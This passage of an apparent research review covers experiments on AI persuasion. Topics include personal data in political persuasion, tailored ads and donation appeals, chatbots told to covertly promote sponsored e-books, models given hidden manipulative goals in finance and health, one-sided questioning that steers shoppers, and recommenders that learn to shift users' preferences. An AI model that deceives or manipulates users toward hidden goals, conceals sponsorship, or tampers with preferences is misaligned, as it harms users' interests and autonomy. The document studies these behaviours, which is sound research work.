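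Spending outside the platform matters too. If Lin buys a lamp on Alibaba instead of a similar one elsewhere, her total spending hardly changes, and she may have found a better lamp. If personalized recommendations lead people to spend more overall, save less or fall behind on bills, it becomes more plausible that the recommendations are steering them. Alipay's cash-loan test left out these outcomes.

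A platform can also measure its influence more directly by randomly changing what people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix showed more titles from a particular category, such as unscripted shows, to eight groups of about a million users for five weeks. If people watch more of whatever a platform promotes, regardless of their earlier tastes, the platform has power over their choices. Asking them later whether they were glad they watched would help show whether that power benefited them.

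Both readings could be right about different people. If personalization helps most customers find better products but leads a few into debt, average satisfaction might rise while those few are badly harmed. Researchers would therefore need to report outcomes separately for people who may be easier to pressure, such as those who are short of money.

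## Persuasion experiments that give AI models information about the target

Alibaba and Meta used personal data to decide which products and ads people saw. An assistant could also use personal data to decide what to say. Suppose a campaign group instructs Lin's assistant to win her support for a new rail line. The assistant could talk about cheaper fares, cleaner air or a faster trip to her parents' town, and it might be able to tell from her records which argument to choose. To measure how much such information adds to persuasion, researchers give an AI model facts about some people but not others, and compare how far the two groups' opinions or choices move.

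### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. One group then had a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with a model that argued for the position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the position again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the first group averaged 60 and the control group 51.5, the effect would be 8.5 percentage points.

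Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the person's starting rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these conversations came with a fuller profile, which included the rating and reasons as well as the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and view of how much the issue mattered. In the second and third experiments, they also used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It selected the best of at least 12 replies at each turn, and in a random half of conversations its input included the full profile.

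Across the three methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. The 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. But no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Most of the other changes that the researchers tested did more:

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 |
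| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, openly available Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, AI companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |

The reward model is part of post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the level of the far larger GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The companies' own post-training seems to matter even more than the reward model, since two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

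Two of the strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested depend on learning about the person during the conversation. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the person's views before arguing. In moral reframing, it ties the position to the person's values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and the number of these claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of conditions would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. A model can therefore be both persuasive and misleading without any information about its target.

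### Why a profile may add so little

Personalization can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose that for half of a city's residents, hearing about fares would raise support for the rail line by 10 points and hearing about clean air would raise it by 8, while for the other half it is the reverse. Without information about the residents, a model would raise support by 9 points on average, whichever argument it used. If it were always told which half a person belongs to, it could use the better argument each time and raise support by 10 points, so even perfect information would add only 1 point.

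Real profiles are imperfect. If a profile points to the better argument with probability p, and the two arguments differ by d points, then:

gain = (p − 1/2) × d

With d = 2, a profile that is correct 75% of the time adds half a point, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A profile that is usually wrong makes the gain negative, so the model would do better without it.

Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people respond to arguments in much the same way, but a small average gain could also come from an uninformative profile. If the better argument moved each person by 14 points and the worse one by 4, people would differ a lot in which argument worked on them. Under the formula, a profile that was right only 55% of the time would still add just half a point, while a better profile could add up to 5. This experiment can't fully separate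 the two explanations.

Even models without a profile got some information about the people they were talking to. Conversations averaged seven turns, so people had plenty of chances to explain what they thought, and any model could respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be less than it would add to an ad or a notification.

### GPT-4 in short debates

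A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), has a much more dramatic headline result. The researchers had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each participant a side at random. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

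The paper reports that people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent after a debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 out of 100 people agreed more with a human opponent after a debate, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 81.2% gives about 0.45, or about 31 people out of 100.

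The comparison behind the 81.2% is with human opponents who had no personal data, so the figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the data:

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

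Isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so personal data raised the odds by about 49%. The interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes both no effect and a doubling. The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that p-value to a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they now say that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage from personalization.

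The format may also have favored personalization. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the many facts that worked so well in the larger experiment. Because participants had to argue for an assigned side, they tended to finish more convinced of that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. It is unclear how the personal data might have helped, since the style of GPT-4's arguments was very similar with and without it on measures such as emotional tone and analytical language.

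### Ads that match a personality

Research on psychological targeting predates these debates. Sandra Matz, a co-author of the 2019 study that inferred personality from spending, and her colleagues ran field tests that matched appeals to people's psychological traits and reported substantial changes in behavior. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported four studies in which messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit a person's psychological profile did better than messages without personalization. These results are the main reason to expect tailoring messages to personality to be more persuasive than tailoring them to age or party.

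A newer advertising study gives only partial support. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one of four one-line ads for a fictional phone. Two ads targeted people high in openness and two targeted people high in neuroticism, with one ad in each pair written by GPT-3.5 and the other by a human. The GPT-3.5 ad for open people scored 4.14 out of 5 among open people and 3.71 among everyone else. People high in neuroticism rated the GPT-3.5 ad aimed at them slightly lower than other people did, but the difference was well within chance.

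Even the favorable result has an alternative explanation. It compares how two kinds of people rated the same ad, and people who are open to new things may rate any new phone higher. A better test would show open people either the openness ad or an ad for a general audience and compare their ratings, but the study had no general-audience ad.

In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used no information about the viewer. They asked 800 people to choose between an AI-made ad and a human-made one, and 59.1% chose the AI's. Appeals to expert authority and to popularity did best. This result doesn't show what personalization would have added, but it suggests that an untailored AI ad can already be strong competition for a tailored one.

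### Donation appeals for the right and the wrong person

Using wrong information about a person can make a message less persuasive than using none. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), each participant saw six short posts from American cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Some posts were generic, some addressed someone of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest addressed someone with the opposite characteristics. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

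In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts lowered donations. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post.

These averages mix human and AI writing. In the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from the first but changed the participants and the human writers, who were now ordinary people writing for others like themselves. Participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94 out of 7, its correctly tailored posts at 4.93, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. So there is little sign that tailoring made the AI's posts more convincing, and better evidence that wrong tailoring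 made them less convincing. The posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a better post could have taken money from another charity without making anyone more generous.

Joining records risks mistakes of this kind. An advertising network may attach a stranger's purchases to Lin, or an assistant may conclude from pharmacy bills that she is ill when she was buying medicine for her father. Adding data from another domain can correct such errors or introduce new ones.

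### A chatbot that receives heart rate and pupil size

An assistant connected to a watch or headset could also adapt to a person's physical reactions during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people, who each wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. In each conversation, the model argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, it also received heart rate and pupil size measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

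Before they knew, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the model's position on a seven-point scale with the signals than without them (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without.

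This is the largest gain from personal data in any of these experiments, but the data may not have caused it, because Wei and colleagues introduced the signals and the instructions together. In a pilot, judges noticed emotional adaptation in almost all replies when the model had both, in 15% with the instructions alone and in 3% with the signals alone. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote, but nobody checked whether it had identified people's feelings correctly. Its style also changed in a way that might persuade anyone. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% without them. Giving the model another person's heartbeat, with the same instructions, would show whether the signals need to come from the person being persuaded.

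After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points. That might mean disclosure protects people, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session, when participants may also have been getting tired of the arguments. The researchers found no matching change in how far opinions moved.

### AI persuasion without a profile

Current models can be more persuasive than experts even without a profile of the target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The study covered 18,978 conversations and did not test personalization. The models moved opinions by around 14 points, 4.6 more than the debaters or 5.9 more than the canvassers, depending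 on the experiment. In a separate test with a £1 bonus, Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

The models' advantage again seems to come from the amount of information they present. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models went from about 37 claims per conversation to 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

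The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) instead found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and most of the estimates came from single messages instead of conversations. Only one of the studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization, so the meta-analysis can't establish what personal data adds.

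### Why the results disagree

Sample size probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to measure a gain of 0.43 points. If the true gain is usually that small, a study with 150 debates per condition will nearly always miss it. When such a study finds a statistically significant gain, the estimate will usually be much too high, because a gain that small can reach significance in so few debates only when chance inflates the estimate.

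Personalization doesn't consistently improve results on either ratings or actions, so the choice of outcome explains less than one might expect. People can admire an argument without changing their minds, and in the bodily-signals study, ratings of persuasiveness rose more than opinions changed. But in the second donation experiment, correctly tailored posts received more money while ratings of the AI's posts stayed about the same. Personalization could still work differently for purchases than for politics and charity, and the next section covers a book-shopping experiment that measured what people chose.

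A poor profile can't be the whole explanation either. The digital-twin results suggest that information closely related to a question helps most in predicting someone's answer. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models that kind of information, the person's own reasons for their opinion, and still gained less than a point. Prediction and uplift differ here too. If Lin writes that the rail line will cost too much, a model can predict that she will vote against it, but what she wrote doesn't show whether a lower cost estimate would change her mind or whether she would find another objection.

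The strength of the generic message is a more promising explanation. A model that makes 37 claims is likely to include the one that matters to Lin, even without any information about Lin. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as one possible reason why messages with more claims are more persuasive, though their data can't confirm it. If this is right, making many claims can substitute for having a profile in a long conversation, and personal data should matter most where there is room for only one argument, as in a notification or a short ad.

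The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4's short debate turns and the donation posts, which were limited to 280 characters, fit the idea, but the gains in both studies are uncertain. In the largest test, the gain from personalization was about the same across experiments, although some used much stronger models than others. An experiment that varied both message length and personal data could settle the question.

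Nearly all of these studies also measured the effect of a single conversation, and such effects fade. In the largest test, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An assistant that talks to Lin every day could renew the effect and learn from her reactions which arguments work on her, but none of these experiments tested this.

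An assistant would be slow to learn which arguments work best on one person if their effects differ only slightly. Suppose one style of argument moves Lin 2 points more than another, and her ratings vary between conversations for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the assistant would need about 390 conversations in each style. If the difference were 10 points, 16 in each style would be enough. A company with millions of users could collect 390 conversations in each style within minutes, but it would learn what works on people like Lin rather than on Lin herself.

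### Questionnaires instead of recorded behavior

The main gap in this research is that none of the models received months of payments, trips, food orders or messages. Most received answers to a short questionnaire, and the only behavioral data came from a few minutes of heartbeat and pupil measurements. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a super-app or a connected assistant could do with its records.

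Recorded behavior could be less useful for targeting messages than a ten-question personality questionnaire. The 2019 spending study's predictions of Big Five traits would place a person on the correct side of the average only about 55% of the time. By the formula above, an advertiser who used such predictions to choose between a message for open people and one for everyone else would get only about a tenth of the gain from knowing the trait perfectly.

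Records could also be more useful, because they contain facts that no personality test asks about. Lin's messages show that she may leave her job, her train tickets how often she would use the new line, and her bank account whether the fare matters to her. A persuader could use these facts to choose arguments, and some of them to choose when to make those arguments. We don't know whether this would persuade her more than a well-informed generic argument.

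To find out, researchers could run the experiment from the first section with an assistant instead of a recommender, and add a group in which the assistant reads somebody else's records. That group would show whether any gain comes from knowing the person or from the assistant arguing differently when it has a profile. If the gain is as small as in the *Science* experiment, the study would need tens of thousands of volunteers willing to share their records, and few organizations other than the platforms could recruit that many.

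## AI assistants told to steer purchases and decisions

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far measured opinions. A shopping assistant influences what people choose, and it has more control than a debater. If Lin asks for a novel, the assistant can decide which books to show her, in what order, and how warmly to describe each one.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well an assistant can use this control to promote particular products. The first of its two experiments ran in January 2026. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT that same month, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

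### Five ways to promote an e-book

The participants were 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive afterward from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles priced between $2.99 and $10. (The researchers later found they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments.) The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

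Salvi and colleagues compared five conditions:

- **Search placement.** People used an ordinary search page, with two unlabeled sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Chat placement.** People talked to an AI model that showed them five books at a time. The sponsored book came first, but all five had their original catalog descriptions.
- **Active persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the model wrote the descriptions. Its instructions told it to push people strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
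- **Persuasion with labels.** The model had the same goal, but people received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The instructions told the model to persuade without raising suspicion, partly by keeping its descriptions of all five books about the same length.

In the chat conditions, each person talked to one of five leading models of the time, chosen at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b).

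| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
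| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Putting the sponsored book first in the chat made little difference: about 27% of people chose it, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random. Telling the model to promote the book raised that share by 34.4 percentage points. Because the book came first under both chat placement and active persuasion, the increase is the effect of the model's persuasion, which swayed nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen another book. The five models did not differ significantly.

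With labels and a warning, the share was 5.7 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so labels may still have helped somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the labeled group two weeks after the unlabeled one. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Other experiments also found that simple notices did little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure reduced persuasion only when people saw the chatbot's actual instructions.

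### Why few people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, toward which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Under active persuasion, the score was low because most people noticed no bias. Among the 22.3% who did, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the two placement conditions, about 11% of people reported bias, but they were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Some people apparently report bias whatever they see, and the 14.6% rate under concealed persuasion was not clearly higher than that 11%.

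When the models had to conceal their persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Salvi and colleagues traced most of this drop to changes in how the models wrote. Under active persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and nearly all contained extra praise. The models also added caveats to the other books or described them in a single flat line. They did less of this when they had to be subtle.

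Playing down the competing books was more strongly correlated with success than praising the sponsored one. Sponsored books did especially well in conversations where the model attached more caveats to their competitors or described them more dully. The models chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so this correlation doesn't show that the tactics caused the success. Outright false claims were rare, which makes this kind of steering hard to police. An assistant could give Lin two enthusiastic paragraphs about one novel and a dry sentence about each of the other four without saying anything false.

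### What the models knew about each person

Before shopping, participants gave their age group, gender, education and attitudes to AI, and answered questions about their reading, such as how many books they read a month and what matters to them in choosing one. The published instructions to the models contain none of these answers. The models seem to have received only what participants typed in the chat, the catalog's facts about each book, and information on which books were sponsored.

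That was enough for the models to personalize their pitches. When actively persuading, they linked sponsored books to the person's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did other books. If Lin mentioned that she wanted something short and funny for a train ride, a model could use that to pitch her a sponsored book.

An assistant can therefore steer people strongly without months of records about them. This fits the largest political experiment, in which personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. People tell a shopping assistant what they want because they need its help. The catalog search returned the five books closest to each request, so even a randomly sponsored book was usually a plausible choice. The model also controlled how the competing books were presented, while a political persuader has no such control over the competition.

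No group's assistant in the e-book experiments had records, so the experiments do not show whether records would add anything. Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser could do better by matching sponsored products to people's tastes. Records might also reveal when Lin is about to buy something, before she opens a chat. A choice among similar novels is probably easy to influence, and an assistant might need to know more to influence a purchase that people care more about.

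In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did vary whether the assistant used personal information, though only a little of it. They asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For half of the participants, it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, these references reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. When its tone was warm, with praise and emojis, the references did not reduce its effect. No version did better than the neutral assistant that ignored people's backgrounds.

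Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between versions. However, the researchers fixed the arguments in advance, so the assistant could use a person's background only to rephrase them. A profile would probably be more useful for choosing which argument to make.

Talking to an assistant does not always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied 572 people, some of whom discussed with ChatGPT-5.5 how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Their decisions were no different from those of people who had discussed it with nobody. This does not contradict the e-book result, because deciding how much to give away is unlike choosing a novel, but it is a reason not to expect similar effects everywhere.

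### Policy, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tested steering on more serious subjects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal, such as getting a person to oppose a policy or put more money into a particular fund.

In the explicit steering condition, the researchers told the model to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make up information. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model. The cards also favored one side, so the experiments measure how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does.

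Participants then faced decisions they believed had real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a nonprofit. In finance, they first divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their plan, with the chance that the bonus would double or halve. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser about a dietary supplement and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the nonprofits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

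These percentages come from the study's published counts. The switching figures cover only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to the nonprofit | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
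| Staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, and it generally changed beliefs more than behavior. Chance could explain the increases in donations and supplement trials, but not the rise in staked bonuses. However, people staked their bonuses on their own final plan, whatever it was, so some of that rise may have come from the chat making them more confident rather than from their following the model's advice.

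In health, the cards were a strong baseline. They took the form of reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions in the finance experiments. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions.

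Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or pay in the policy and health experiments, although their existing views strengthened less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show only that the countries responded differently to the tasks. The model's effect relative to the cards could still have been the same in all three countries.

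### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning another group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The two versions had about the same effect on people's policy views, petitions and donations. Across the three domains, explicit steering was significantly more effective on only 3 of 12 outcomes, two in health and one in finance.

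One reason may be that a total count mixes tactics that help with tactics that backfire. People's views moved toward the model's side less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. But these correlations could be misleading. If the model appeals to guilt when someone is already resisting, guilt will look ineffective even if it has some effect.

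The model could also use ordinary arguments in both conditions, and those may have produced most of the effect. The count is also uncertain, because the AI judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary purchases and personal problems with GPT-4o. Many moved toward bad choices when the model had a hidden harmful goal, but also giving it a list of established psychological tactics did not increase the share who chose badly. Every version of the assistant, including the honest one, received the participant's personality scores, so the study does not show whether the scores helped the assistant steer people.

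A developer therefore can't tell how much influence a model has just by counting manipulative tactics, though the count is still a useful measure of process harm.

### Steering by choosing the question

An assistant could also steer a purchase by asking about the features on which the sponsored product is strongest, without praising any product. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using a simulation with no human participants. One AI model asked a simulated shopper a single question, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate recommender then chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored.

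Li gave each simulated shopper fixed weights for three product features and scored the products as follows:

value = Σ (weight × score / 10) − (price − lowest price) / 400

Suppose Lin is choosing headphones. Her weights are 0.68 for sound, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. Pair A costs $103 and scores 9, 4 and 6 on these features. Pair B, the sponsored one, costs $114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. Pair A is worth 0.760 to her and pair B only 0.552.

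The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, but never asks about sound. Lin truthfully says comfort, and the recommender picks pair B, which is much more comfortable. A shopper who cared most about comfort would have given the same answer and received the right headphones, so no one could tell from the conversation alone that anything went wrong for Lin.

Li ran 40 test cases with three kinds of instruction. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The share was also 40% when the instruction mentioned the platform's commercial interest but told the recommender to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. This last instruction left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

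An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although the shopper lost substantial value in five of them. A separate check of whether the question covered the main trade-off flagged all 20. An auditor would therefore need to examine the questions as well as the advice.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but not how often it would fool real shoppers. Lin might volunteer that she cares about sound. A profile of her past purchases could show an honest recommender how much she values sound, so that it would not depend on one answer, but a dishonest assistant could use the same profile to work out which question to avoid.

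### Whether a sponsored book does any harm

People who chose the sponsored books may not have lost anything if those books were as good as the others. But Akbulut and colleagues adopt an account of manipulation in which there can still be process harm, meaning harm from the way people are influenced. Under active persuasion, the assistant seemed to be helping people choose while it slanted its descriptions toward a goal it hid from them. People in the labeled condition at least knew that it was promoting some of the books.

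It is harder to establish whether steering leaves readers worse off. Because sponsorship is random, sponsored books are as good as the others on average, but not for each reader. Steering Lin away from the book she would have enjoyed most leaves her worse off if she would have liked it much more than the other four, but hardly affects her if she would have liked all five about equally.

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between conditions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had created genuine conviction. They then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the active persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, about 17%. In the search group, 10 of 133 did, about 8%.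 Some may have decided that the assistant had oversold the book, and others may have resented the steering. After these switches, the two groups still kept their books at nearly the same rate, 32.4% and 31.8%.

This is some evidence against a large loss, but the test can miss smaller ones. Suppose Lin's favorite book is worth $1.80 to her and the sponsored one $1.20. Steering costs her 60 cents, yet she would choose either book over $1. Participants also had little to lose, since about two-thirds preferred $1 to their book, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred $2.

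The result would not apply to a sponsored product that is worse or costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 AI models, after a mild nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The test did not measure what travelers bought.

Sabour and colleagues had people choose between one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or one with a costly subscription. When the assistant had a hidden goal, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions. With the honest assistant, the figure was 28% in one part of the paper and 36% in another. The purchases were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

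A shopping experiment could measure the loss directly by giving people a budget, letting them keep the change, and pricing the sponsored copy of a book $2 above an identical one. If persuasion still moved 34.4% of shoppers to the sponsored copy, the average cost across all shoppers would be 69 cents. The effect would probably be smaller because people could see both prices.

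## Recommenders and chatbots that learn to steer users

The assistants in the e-book experiments promoted sponsored books because they were instructed to. A system can also learn to steer people without such instructions. If training rewards it for clicks or approval over a long period, it can increase its reward by changing people's tastes as well as by catering to them.

### How changing someone can pay

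A recommender trained for the long term tries to maximize a sum of rewards:

total = r(x₁,u₁) + d·r(x₂,u₂) + d²·r(x₃,u₃) + …

Here xₜ is what the recommender shows at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that moment, and r is the reward, such as the chance of a click. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Steering becomes possible because preferences depend on what the user saw before:

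uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, xₜ)

Suppose a video app can show Lin cooking or celebrity gossip. She clicks on cooking half the time and on gossip 30% of the time. Cooking videos don't change her tastes, but showing her one gossip video raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 80%. Showing cooking twice gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average, while showing gossip twice gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. A recommender that counts only the next click would choose cooking, but one that gives the second click more than two-thirds of the weight of the first would choose gossip.

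The sum doesn't depend on whether Lin is glad of the change, so the arithmetic would be the same if a music app played her some jazz and she came to love it.

### Simulated recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a recommender only on its immediate results may not prevent it from learning to steer users. They simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by making its users easier to predict.

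They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happened to make its users more predictable would score better later and be kept, without any planning. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate groups of users so that a copy would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

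A recommender that does plan ahead can find the strategy directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a simulated recommender chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user started with a set chance of clicking on articles from each source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, an effect loosely based on social media research.

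The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the other side, and in the second half it showed articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarize.

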